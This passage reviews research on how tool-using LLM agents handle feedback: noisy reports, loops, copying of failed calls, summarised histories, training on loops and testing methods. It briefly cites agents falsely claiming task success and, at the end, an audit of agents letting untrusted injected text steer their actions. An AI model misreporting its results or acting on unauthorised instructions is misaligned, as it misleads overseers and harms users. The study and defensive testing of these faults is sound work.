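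To test whether the misreadings themselves were helping, Zenkri and Brock used a simulated puzzle with written descriptions and a different model, GPT-4o. With a set probability, they told the agent the opposite of what its action had done, without changing the puzzle itself. The agent succeeded in 23.3% of trials when all reports were true. Its success rate peaked at about 2.85 times that level when 40% of reports were false, then declined. With 30 trials at each setting, this is a rise from 7 successes to about 20, which is unlikely to be chance even after allowing for the choice of the best of six settings.

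A report that is false 40% of the time is nearly worthless. If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, it carries

1 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.03 bits

compared with one bit for a true report. The agent did far better after losing about 97% of the information about what its actions had done.

Zenkri and Brock's explanation is that noise interrupts repetition. If a blocked part doesn't move, the description stays the same, so nothing new prompts the agent to try something else. With 40% of reports reversed, the chance that five failed attempts in a row all produce the same true report is 0.6^5, or about 8%. They counted an action loop whenever a sequence of three or more actions occurred at least twice in a trial. This definition is looser than the one used for tool calls because it ignores the observations. About 80% of trials contained a loop when all reports were true, and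 this share was about 26% lower at the best noise level.

Trials with more action loops also succeeded less often, but that is partly because a failed trial runs to the full 20 actions, which leaves more room for a repeated sequence than a trial that ends after eight. The camera results don't fully fit the explanation either. The model misread images with depth more often than ordinary ones, yet it made slower progress with them. Zenkri and Brock treat the simulation as evidence for a plausible mechanism, and they note that both models are out of date.

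As with closed-loop control, more accurate reports can't hurt an ideal agent, but the puzzle shows that they can hurt one that handles them badly. False results ruined the question-answering agents but helped here because the puzzle opens if the agent happens to make the right moves, whatever it believes about them. More varied behaviour can therefore be enough, whereas answering a question about a film director requires the right facts. An agent that picked parts at random would have been a useful comparison, because if it also solved two-thirds of the puzzles, the noise did no more than make GPT-4o act at random.

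### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

When an agent repeats a failed action, its behaviour often doesn't show whether it missed the observation or took it in and acted badly anyway. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore looked inside the model. They studied two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B in WebShop, the simulated online shop, and in a 5-by-5 grid where the agent sees only neighbouring cells but keeps a record of those it has seen.

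In the grid, they scored each possible move by the distance it would leave to the goal, measured on the part of the map seen so far. They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates these scores from the model's internal activations just before it chooses a move. If the probe ranks the best move first but the model picks a worse one, the activations contained the information needed for the better choice, but that information didn't determine the move.

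This happened in 58.3% of grid decisions for Qwen2.5-7B, 37.5% for GPT-OSS-20B and 34.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. The reverse, in which the model chose well and the probe was wrong, happened in less than 2%. In WebShop, the corresponding figures were 40–44% and 8–13%. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on only 12.6% of grid maps and went back and forth between the same actions on 81%, so a large share of its wasted moves came when the probe could identify a better one from its activations.

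A probe can make a model look better informed than it is. Luo and colleagues trained their probe on the correct scores for 1,200 maps, so it may have learned to combine facts that the model never combined. The probe still ranked moves correctly when the agent had to make a detour, so it wasn't just favouring moves towards the goal, though it may have used other shortcuts. They also shifted the model's activations along the probe's direction and found only limited and inconsistent effects on the model's choices. The probe may therefore be detecting information that is present in the model but not used to choose moves.

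A second kind of push worked better. Luo and colleagues measured how activations naturally differ when one option is better than another, then added that difference to the activations to steer the model towards the move the probe rated better. On 100 new maps, success rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. These gains include the effect of whatever the probe learned from its training data, so they don't prove that the models already contained information about which moves were better.

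The results agree with those from agents that had to think before acting. Agents followed the changing file locks in Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment much more closely if they reasoned just before acting, and gpt-oss-120b used planted solutions more often with a larger reasoning budget. To use an observation, a model evidently has to work out what it implies for the next action, even if the observation is already in the transcript or the activations.

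### Three different faults

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) points out that some information should change a model's beliefs, some should leave them as they are, and some should be ignored. The three kinds of failure are not noticing feedback, noticing it but not acting on it, and trusting it too much. Suppose an agent is about to upload a report and a tool returns the message "disk full". The table shows how a tester could tell these failures apart by changing the message and by asking the agent about it in a separate copy of the transcript.

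| Fault | The tester changes "disk full" to "disk ready" | The tester asks what the tool reported |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | The agent uploads in both cases | It cannot say |
| Noticing but not acting | The agent uploads in both cases | It correctly answers "disk full" |
| Trusting too much | The agent uploads only if the message is "disk ready", even if a more reliable check has just shown the disk to be full | It repeats whichever message it received |

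The sensitivity measure S is near zero for the first two faults and high for the third, so it can't separate the first from the second. The question in the last column may prompt the model to return to a message it passed over when it acted, as the request to consider relevant observations probably did with the planted solutions. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can find the information, but is weaker evidence that the model noticed it when it acted.

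A case in *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows why the distinction matters. An agent had to send messages about passwords to two colleagues, Mike and then Mark. Its click on Mark's name failed, and the screen still showed the conversation with Mike. The agent assumed the click had worked and sent Mark's information to Mike. A more prominent display of the name at the top of the screen might have prevented this if the agent never took the name in, but would not have helped if it read the name and carried on with its plan.

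Over-trust is easiest to measure if the agent commits to an answer before it calls the tool. *ToolGate* (2026) did this with agents that answer questions about images. In 309 cases, the agent's initial answer was right and the tool's output was wrong. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these cases (13.9%). Some answers would have changed anyway, so this figure needs to be compared with the rate for calls that returned correct output. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that such harm is concentrated in cases where the model's own answer was already better supported than the tool's. GPT-4o's low tolerance for a misleading search fits the same pattern.

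Helping an agent notice a problem doesn't guarantee that the agent will solve it. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) studied tools that fail but return normal-looking output. Adding a notice of the failure to the tool's result raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%, even though the agents already had instructions to inspect unexpected outputs. More than 70% of runs still failed. Each notice also listed substitute tools, and the agents switched to one about half the time, so part of the gain came from suggesting what to do.

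Remedies can also do damage of their own. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, showed an agent outdated or missing observations in simulated household tasks, then continued each run in two branches. In one, the harness fetched a fresh observation, and in the other it did nothing. They call it a rescue if the fresh observation turned a failure into a success, and a harm if it did the reverse:

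average effect = rescue rate − harm rate

A gain of three points could mean three rescues and no harms per 100 runs, or 20 rescues and 17 harms. Xiao and colleagues trained a small program on these paired runs to predict when fetching would help, a different task from detecting that an observation is wrong. On new tasks, the program raised the number of successful runs from 211 to 220 out of 300 and never intervened in a run with correct observations. Seven of the nine extra successes came from runs in which the agent had received an observation two actions out of date.

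## Editing the record of past actions

A tester can edit a language-model agent's transcript to show different past actions, much as the extra "right" in the corridor changed the sequence agent's record. Results from such tests on several language models seem to conflict. Adding a failed call to the transcript makes small models far more likely to make that call, but removing a call makes a larger model far more likely to repeat it.

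### Wrong answers in the history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of the seven models in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, more than half of the runs would have had no mistakes for 68 turns.

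Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. This could be because a longer transcript makes a model less accurate, whatever it contains, or because the model's earlier errors make new ones more likely, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To separate these effects, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any loss of accuracy since the first turn with an error-free history is due to length, and any further loss as the share of errors rises is due to the errors.

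A turn counts as correct if the new total follows from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong, so a planted error doesn't automatically make the next answer wrong. Suppose the true total is 40, the edited history shows 45, and the next word is worth 7. The correct answer is 52, and a model that added up everything again and answered 47 would lose the point. Some of the decline could therefore in principle be self-correction. That is unlikely for models that answer directly, because even the largest of them couldn't reliably handle more than six numbers in a single turn.

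Length and self-conditioning both reduced accuracy. Length alone had less effect on larger models, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors. However, these three still showed self-conditioning, becoming less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

Reasoning before answering did solve the problem, at least in the Qwen3 models. With "thinking" mode on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer rather than the most likely continuation of the text. The harness also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help the model treat each turn independently.

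An ordinary model's accuracy still fell when the history contained more errors, even when it was asked to write out its working. When the researchers removed the working from earlier turns, the model stopped writing any, which is another case of a model following its own record. Asking models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem either. A sliding window, which removes older turns from the transcript, reduced self-conditioning in models that answer directly.

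In this task, the environment gives the model no feedback on whether a total is right. The experiment therefore shows that past answers influence later ones, but not whether they would outweigh an observation that contradicts them. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent tasks, including household tasks and WebShop.

### One wrong number, carried forward

An error in the record can also persist without causing new mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time, without reasoning first. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy the record's code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of the sum.

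Serval scored these parts separately. The counter never went wrong in 20 undisturbed runs on each of two machines. The risk of a first error in recognizing duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. This was partly because codes could recur after 150 or 300 records only late in a run. But the model also reported new codes as duplicates more often. On one machine, it did so once in the first half of the runs and 39 times in the second.

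Serval then added 10 to the counter in one line of the model's own output as that line entered the history, shortly after step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the false number and was still 10 too high about 20 steps later, even though the history contained about 100 correct lines before the edit and a visible jump of 11 between neighbouring lines.

Under the running-total task's scoring rule, all these later answers would be correct because each is one more than the last. The model kept an old error but made no new ones, as it would under self-conditioning. A tester who scores only the final number can't distinguish an old error carried forward from new errors. Continuing from the previous line is also a sensible way to count, and the task had asked the model to carry the value forward. The weakness is that the model never checked that value against anything else.

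Self-conditioning probably doesn't explain all of the late errors in recognising duplicates. When Serval counted only the steps before a run's first error of any kind, the rate of these errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on one machine. These histories contained no earlier mistakes that could have caused new ones. However, five errors are weak evidence, and Serval chose this analysis after seeing the data.

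### Does recording a failure discourage a repeat?

When a tool call fails, the harness normally adds both the call and the error message to the transcript, on the assumption that the model will learn from them. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this assumption with a measure called corrective gain:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C + a + o_fail)

Here C is the transcript before the attempt, a is the failed call and o_fail is the error message. A positive G means the record makes the model less likely to write the same call again, and a negative G means it makes a repeat more likely. G is measured in nats, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7.

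The record adds both the text of the call and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan used another version of the transcript in which the tool acknowledges the call without saying whether it worked (o_neutral). The change then splits into a copying term and a meaning term:

copying term = log π(a | C + a + o_neutral) − log π(a | C)

meaning term = log π(a | C + a + o_fail) − log π(a | C + a + o_neutral)

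−G = copying term + meaning term

If a model learns from error messages, its meaning term should be negative, and large enough to outweigh any copying.

In one item, an agent in a simulated office has to look up a colleague. The correct call is find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann'). The failed call, find_contacts(name='Dana Bergmann'), names a tool that doesn't exist. Suppose the failed call has a log-probability of −15 before the attempt. This starting value is invented, but the changes in the table are the averages for SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model tested.

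| Transcript | Log-probability of the wrong call | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | −15.00 | About 1 in 3 million |
| With the wrong call and a neutral reply | −3.33 | About 1 in 28 |
| With the wrong call and the error message | −1.09 | About 1 in 3 |

The copying term is 11.67, the meaning term is 2.24, and the corrective gain is −13.91. The call's presence in the transcript made repeating it much more likely, and the error message raised the probability another ninefold instead of reducing it. Gumaan suggests this is because the message names the tool and its argument again.

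The next table gives the averages for all six models. The repeat probability is the failed call's share of the total probability of four candidates: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. An exact repeat means the model would write the failed call word for word if it always chose the most probable next token.

| Model | Corrective gain | Copying term | Meaning term | Repeat probability, before and after | Exact repeats after the failure |
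|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.9 | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14, 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12, 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01, 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.5 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01, 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.4 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01, 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05, 0.48 | 27% |

On average, recording the failure raised the probability of repeating the failed call from 0.06 to 0.54, and 83% of the effect came from the text of the call. (In two rows, the sum of the printed terms differs from the total by up to half a nat.) Copying mechanisms such as induction heads would produce this pattern. The correct call also became more probable because it shares most of its text with the failed one, but its log probability rose by only 4.3 nats on average, compared with 17.4 for the failed call.

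Three of the models also tried to repair short Python programs, using real error messages from the Python interpreter. The corrective gain was again about −1 nat per token of the repeated text. Here the meaning term was slightly negative, so the error messages pushed the models away from the faulty program, but the opposing effect of copying was many times larger.

Gumaan also replaced the failure message with one reporting success. In five of the six models, this changed the log-probability of a repeat by less than one nat on average. Such a small difference is weak evidence that a model ignores feedback, because a search that has already succeeded doesn't need repeating either. A model that understood both messages perfectly might avoid the call in both cases.

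All of these models are tiny by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models that self-conditioned in the running-total task, is nearly 400 times the size of SmolLM2-1.7B. Among the three SmolLM2 models, the effect shrank with size because the larger ones copied less, not because they made better use of the error message. A straight line fitted to all six results (on a logarithmic scale of size) reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Gumaan warns against using this figure, which ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out. Gumaan did not test whether the largest models show the effect.

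### Removing a call from the record

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, made the opposite edit to a larger model, Qwen3-8B. Their main test set was CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. They find loops with this rule:

s_t = 1 if κ(a_t) = κ(a_i) and o_t = o_i for some earlier step i, and 0 otherwise

The function κ removes differences in spacing and in the order of arguments. A step with s_t = 1 is a looping action, and the loop rate is the share of runs with at least one such action. In one run, the agent had to count clusters of servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server and got the cell (3, 0), but it didn't mark the cell as visited, so two more searches returned the same cell.

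The researchers took 300 points, drawn from 253 tasks, where the agent was about to act, and prepared two versions of the transcript at each point. One kept the most recent call and its result, and the other left them out. They sampled the next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the transcript included the call and its result, and in 48.8% when it didn't.

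A second experiment used 150 points where the agent had looped and 80 where a retry was reasonable because the same call had already returned different results. The table shows how often the model made the call under six versions of the transcript.

| Version of the transcript | Where the agent had looped | Where a retry was reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Ends before the call was first made | 73.7% | 68.4% |
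| The same, plus a note that the call was proposed but not run | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| The same note, plus the result the call would return | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| Ends just after the call was first made | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Full history up to the decision | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| Full history without the earlier call | 53.3% | 64.8% |

A note that only mentioned the call had no effect on how often the model repeated it. Adding the result made a repeat much less likely, and a record of the model running the call reduced the rate further. The model therefore used what the call had returned. With the full history, it repeated the call three times as often when a retry made sense as when it was pointless, so it also distinguished between the two cases.

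The wording of the record mattered little. At another set of 150 looping points, the model repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the call and its result, and 18.9% with only the returned value. With no record, it repeated the call in 43.3% of samples. If this model were strongly inclined to copy the text of the call, removing the text but keeping the value should have reduced repetition, and it did not.

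### Why the results differ

The two studies agree on the effect of deleting a call. Gumaan also let Qwen2.5-0.5B work on 24 office tasks by itself, for up to six steps each. With the usual transcript, 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of earlier failures. When the harness deleted every failed call, 80% were, which is close to the maximum. A run with one successful call followed by five identical failed calls would also have a rate of 80%, because the first failure isn't a repeat.

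Deleting the call restores the context that produced it, so a model that always chooses the most probable token will write the same call again. Random sampling would add some variety, but when Chen and colleagues sampled Qwen3-8B's actions, it still made the same call nearly half the time.

So a record of failure made repeats more likely in one of Gumaan's tests and less likely in the other. Qwen2.5-0.5B took part in both, so model size can't explain the reversal. A better explanation is that the two tests used different kinds of failed call. In the first test, Gumaan created the failed calls by altering correct ones, to test every model on the same items. The models were unlikely to make these mistakes themselves, so the transcript introduced them. In the free runs, Qwen2.5-0.5B generated the failed calls itself. Without a record of the failure, nothing in its input made a different call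 more likely the next time.

The model in Chen and colleagues' experiments also chose the calls itself, and made them about 70% of the time before it had any record of them. A record may therefore make a model more likely to make a call it would hardly have considered, and less likely to make one it already favoured. Testers could check this by measuring corrective gain for a model's own mistakes and for planted ones in the same tasks.

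Model size may still explain part of the difference between the two studies. Copying was weaker in the larger SmolLM2 models, and Qwen3-8B showed little sign of copying when the wording of its record changed. But the studies also used different tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Whether the call had failed probably also matters. An agent still needs the contact after a failed search for a colleague, and the correct call looks almost the same as the wrong one. But it has little reason to repeat a CodeGym call that has returned a usable result. Even in CodeGym, the record reduced repetition much less where a retry was reasonable.

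The difference in measurement can exaggerate the conflict but can't create it. In Qwen3-0.6B, recording a failure raised the log-probability of the failed call by 21.5 nats, yet that exact call never ranked first, so a tester who looked only at the model's actions would have seen no repeats. In other models, the record did change which call ranked first, so the effect isn't limited to probabilities too small to matter.

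The benefit of the sliding window in the running-total task is consistent with this. Each turn there brings a new word, so the model never faces the same situation twice, and removing old answers mostly removes old errors. After a failed call, however, the failure may be the only new information an agent has, so deleting it would return the agent to the same situation. Gumaan argues that the context must change after a failure, but in some way other than adding the failed call. False reports may similarly have helped GPT-4o with the mechanical puzzle by changing an otherwise identical context.

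### When the harness summarises the history

Many harnesses also remove past actions in normal use, replacing the older part of the transcript with a summary when it exceeds a length limit. In Chen and colleagues' main setting, this happens at 4,096 tokens. The harness keeps the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and the model summarises the rest.

Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of CodeGym runs with its full history and in 57.3% with summaries. The rate rose from 51.0% when summarising began at 8,192 tokens to 64.7% when it began earlier, at 2,048. Summarising also raised the rate from 33.3% to 42.9% for Qwen3-14B and from 26.0% to 38.5% for Qwen3-32B, but made no difference to Llama-3.1-8B, which looped in about 44% of runs either way.

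Google's Gemini models looped more too. The table covers only the tasks long enough to need a summary.

| Model | Tasks | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 191 | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 226 | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 139 | 33.1% | 61.9% |

In their main text, Chen and colleagues report an increase of 2.9 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro, instead of 1.9. The higher figure compares all runs with full history against only the longer runs with summaries, and longer runs contain more loops anyway. Each model also had just one run per setting, and summarising began at only 1,400 tokens. We can therefore infer little from the results about how often these models would loop if they could keep much longer histories.

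Lost records explain only part of the looping. In 25.2% of Qwen3-8B's runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that was still recorded word for word in its transcript, which is close to the 29.0% loop rate with full history. Keeping an explicit list or trace of past actions in the summaries didn't help much, as 52.0% to 62.7% of those runs still had loops. These agents often repeated a call despite having the record they needed, much as the small models held information about a better move without using it.

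Runs with loops failed more often than runs without them. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of looping runs and 12% of the others. As with the UI-TARS agent on OSWorld, harder tasks may explain part of the gap.

### Rewriting the failure or blocking the repeat

If the text of a failed call encourages small models to repeat it, a harness could describe the failure without quoting the call. Gumaan tested this and other changes on SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table shows how much each change affected the log-probability of repeating the failed call, relative to the usual transcript. Negative numbers mean a repeat became less likely.

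| Change to the transcript | Effect in nats |
|---|---|
| Shorter error message | −0.28 |
| Longer error message with a hint | −0.20 |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.07 |
| Error message that quotes the failed call | +0.71 |
| Failed call moved to an earlier place | −0.88 |
| Same failure recorded twice | +3.33 |
| Same failure recorded three times | +4.03 |
| A different wrong call recorded instead | −13.71 |
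| Call replaced by a description of the failure | −16.37 |
| Call replaced by a bare note that an attempt failed | −18.62 |

The effects of the first three changes are indistinguishable from zero. Even an error message that named the right argument did not make a repeat measurably less likely. Removing the call's text had by far the largest effect, and adding an explanation of the failure did not reduce repeats further. Across all six models, replacing the text with a description removed 76% of the increase in repeats caused by the usual record.

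These are still probabilities for mistakes the model didn't generate itself, so the free runs with Qwen2.5-0.5B are a better guide to what a harness would gain. Those runs also included a block that stops the model from completing any call that has already failed.

| Harness | Tasks solved | Failures that repeat an earlier one | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual transcript | 42% | 31% | 29% |
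| Instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Description instead of the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Failed call deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Failed calls blocked | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and block | 33% | 7% | 4% |

(In this table, a loop means that the agent used up its six steps and repeated an action along the way.)

Blocking reduced repeats but didn't help the agent solve more tasks. In one run, when the agent could no longer repeat a faulty call for writing a file, it made the same call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. Repetition was only one of its problems. In 18% of its actions, it wrote ordinary sentences where the harness expected a tool call. The instruction led to four more solved tasks, but with only 24 tasks, Gumaan declines to draw a conclusion about why.

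Chen and colleagues tried a similar block with Qwen3-8B. Their harness returned the earlier result with a warning instead of running a repeated call. In 71.3% of tasks, the agent still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the block, and its success rate stayed at about 25%. Reminding the agent when it got stuck didn't reduce loops either.

Making the output more varied didn't help. Raising the sampling temperature to 0.7 increased the loop rate from 57.3% to 63.3%. In Qiu and colleagues' diffusion models, by contrast, a higher temperature usually reduced retries. A penalty on repeated tokens, which should weaken copying, raised the loop rate to 65.7%. Runs were also longer in both conditions, which gave the agent more chances to loop.

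A reminder can work if it supplies the missing information. In the ledger task, Serval found that irrelevant text before every record made the counter fail in all 20 runs on each machine. In a follow-up with shorter runs, the counter failed in 15 of 20. It never failed when the harness also stated the last correct count before every record, but it failed in 19 of 20 runs when neutral text of the same length replaced this reminder.

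A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of 15 runs that needed one, 8 returned to the correct count for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again. The experimenter supplied the correct count. A real harness could supply a count of processed records, but it may be unable to check whether the agent's current theory about a software fault is right.

### Training on the agent's own loops

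Chen and colleagues also used loops as training data. They take a looping action and the first later action in the same run that is neither a repeat nor the same call. In the server example, this pairs the repeated search with the later call that marks the cell as visited. They then train the model to prefer the second action to the first, given the history just before the loop. The method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the loss

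−log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ] )

where x is the history, y⁺ is the action that broke the loop, y⁻ is the looping action and π_ref is the model before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change. The loss falls as the trained model shifts probability from y⁻ to y⁺. Nobody has to label the right answers, and 82.6% of the 8,000 training pairs came from runs that failed.

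Training reduced Qwen3-8B's loop rate with summaries from 57.3% to 6.1%. The average run shrank from 15.0 steps to 4.7, but the success rate barely changed (25.1% before and 25.9% after). The same method reduced the loop rate to about 12–13% in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models and raised each model's success rate by about seven percentage points.

The training pair needed both the looping action and the action that broke the loop. Training the 8-billion-parameter model only to imitate the action that broke the loop left the loop rate at 37.7%. Pairing the looping action with a random action from the same history left the rate at 41.9%.

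Stopping sooner leaves the agent less time to loop, but it explains at most part of the improvement, because looping also fell from 22.3% to 4.1% of the actions that runs took between the sixth and tenth steps. On the tasks where the trained agent answered fastest, stopping sooner didn't lower its success rate. It solved 30.1% of those runs in under three steps on average, while the untrained agent took 13 to solve the same share. Most of the untrained agent's extra steps on these tasks evidently achieved nothing.

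Results outside CodeGym were mixed. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on loops from several environments looped less in all four other environments in the main comparison. In AppWorld, its loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but its success rate also fell slightly, from 7.0% to 5.8%. In ScienceWorld, which simulates simple science experiments, it still looped in 83.5% of runs.

The experiment with six versions of the transcript suggests that training on CodeGym made the agent less inclined to repeat calls in general, even when it had no record of the earlier call. At points where the untrained agent had looped, deleting the earlier call raised repetition from 16.5% to 53.3% before training, but only from 8.3% to 20.7% afterwards. The trained agent also made fewer reasonable retries with the full history, 36.1% compared with 51.7%. The fall in loops therefore doesn't show that it had learned to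 consult its record more carefully.

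## What this means for building and testing tool-using agents

A developer can combine edits to observations and edits to recorded actions into a test battery small enough to run on a single agent.

### A battery for one agent

The tester first collects decision points from the agent's own logs. Each is a transcript that stops just before a tool call. The tester then freezes the transcript, so that every sample starts from the same text and no live tool runs. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks on this principle. Each contains a request and a failed tool call, and a simulator returns the same failure every time.

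The most useful points to test are those where the latest observation should decide the next call. Suppose an agent is told to call check_status until a job finishes, and then call fetch_output. It also has a wait tool, which pauses for a minute and returns the job's status. The tester prepares four versions of the transcript, combining each possible last call (check_status or wait) with each returned status ("running" or "finished"). The right next call depends only on the status. If the transcript includes the agent's reasoning before the last call, the tester should delete it from all four versions, because it could contradict the edited record.

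The table shows the share of samples in which one agent called check_status next. The results are invented. In the original transcript, the agent calls check_status and gets back "running". The tester sampled this transcript twice to control for chance.

| Last recorded call | Status "running" | Status "finished" |
|---|---|---|
| check_status | 92% (second batch: 90%) | 48% |
| wait | 85% | 12% |

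Changing only the status lowers the rate by 44 points when the record shows check_status and by 73 points when it shows wait. Changing only the recorded call makes a difference of 7 points while the job is running and 36 points once it has finished. The agent therefore uses the status, but a recorded check_status makes it four times as likely to check a job that has already finished. The difference between the two status effects is the interaction:

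(48 − 92) − (12 − 85) = 29 points

An interaction near zero would mean that the agent responds to the status equally strongly whichever call is in its record.

Other agents would produce other patterns. These rates are also invented.

| Agent | check_status, "running" | check_status, "finished" | wait, "running" | wait, "finished" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the status | 90% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
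| Repeats the recorded call | 90% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Always checks | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A tester who changed only the status could not tell the last two agents apart. The one that always checks may have missed the status or misunderstood its instructions, and asking it about the status in a separate copy of the transcript would help show which. The tester should also note what the agent does instead of checking. If it reads "finished" and resubmits the job, it has responded to the status, but wrongly.

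The recorded calls should be ones the agent often makes on its own. Gumaan's small models copied planted mistakes that they would rarely have made themselves, so a test with an unusual call in the record could overstate how much the agent relies on its own history.

### How many samples the battery needs

To compare two rates p₁ and p₂ at one decision point, the number of samples needed for each version is about

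n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Telling 45% from 55% takes about 390 samples per version, but telling 5% from 15% takes about 140, because measured rates near 0 or 100% vary less by chance. In the first table, about 22 samples per version would be enough to detect the 36-point gap, but the 7-point gap would need about 320.

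A result at one decision point may not hold at others. To make a claim about the agent in general, the tester needs many points, and the standard error of the average effect is

SE = √( (τ² + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / k) / m )

where m is the number of points, k is the number of samples per version at each point, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effect from one point to another. Detecting an average effect of 10 points requires a standard error of about 3.6 points. If τ is 30 points and the rates are near 50%, eight samples per version at each of 120 points would be enough. With only 20 points, the standard error would stay above 6.7 points however many samples the tester took, so adding points is usually a better use of the budget.

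Zhu and colleagues collected 1,200 responses under each of three sets of instructions, but these came from only 100 tasks. Models' rates of falsely claiming success differed by 21.9 points between two of the sets. The 95% interval for that difference was wide, from 16.2 to 28.0 points, because the researchers treated each task as the independent unit. Treating every response as independent would have narrowed the margin to about 2.4 points on either side.

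### Responding to the right source

A large response to an observation is good only if it is warranted. For example, the question-answering agents whose performance collapsed when their searches returned false pages were highly sensitive to tool output. Even accurate text may come from a source that has no authority over the decision. If a user asks an agent to send a contract to Alice, and a note on a web page names a different recipient, the agent may read the note but shouldn't use it to decide where to send the contract.

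Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested this by changing only the authority of a source. They wrote or adapted 450 tasks and examined three choices in each: the tool and two of its arguments. They treated each choice separately because a source's authority depends on the decision. For example, an outdated address in the agent's memory is irrelevant to whether to send an email, but the agent could use it instead of the correct recipient's address.

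Each prompt included one added statement, with its source labelled as either trusted and current or untrusted and external. Its wording and position stayed the same under both labels. Some statements supported the correct choice and others competed with it, such as "Cancel Order, not Exchange Items". Changing the label changed the agent's choice in 1.7% of cases with a supporting statement and 5.4% of cases with a competing one. The next table covers the competing statements.

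| Model | Errors, no statement added | Errors, labelled trusted | Errors, labelled untrusted | Choices that changed with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 1.0% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0% | 6.3% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 14.7% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5% | 31.7% | 28.1% | 15.0% |

The last column is easy to misread. Llama-3.3-70B often changed its choice with the label, and this was mostly to its credit, since the untrusted statement barely raised its error rate. Qwen3-30B rarely changed its choice, but the competing statement tripled its errors whichever label it had. It was insensitive to the source and still let an unauthorised one influence its decisions. (Errors with a trusted competing statement are harder to judge, because two trusted sources then disagree.)

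All of these prompts included a policy stating which sources could decide. Removing the policy raised the average error rate with untrusted competing statements from 9.5% to 14.9%. Most of the increase came from Mistral, whose error rate rose from 2.7% to 20.8%, while the policy didn't reduce DeepSeek's errors. A written rule is therefore worth including, but it doesn't reliably keep unauthorised text from affecting an agent's actions.

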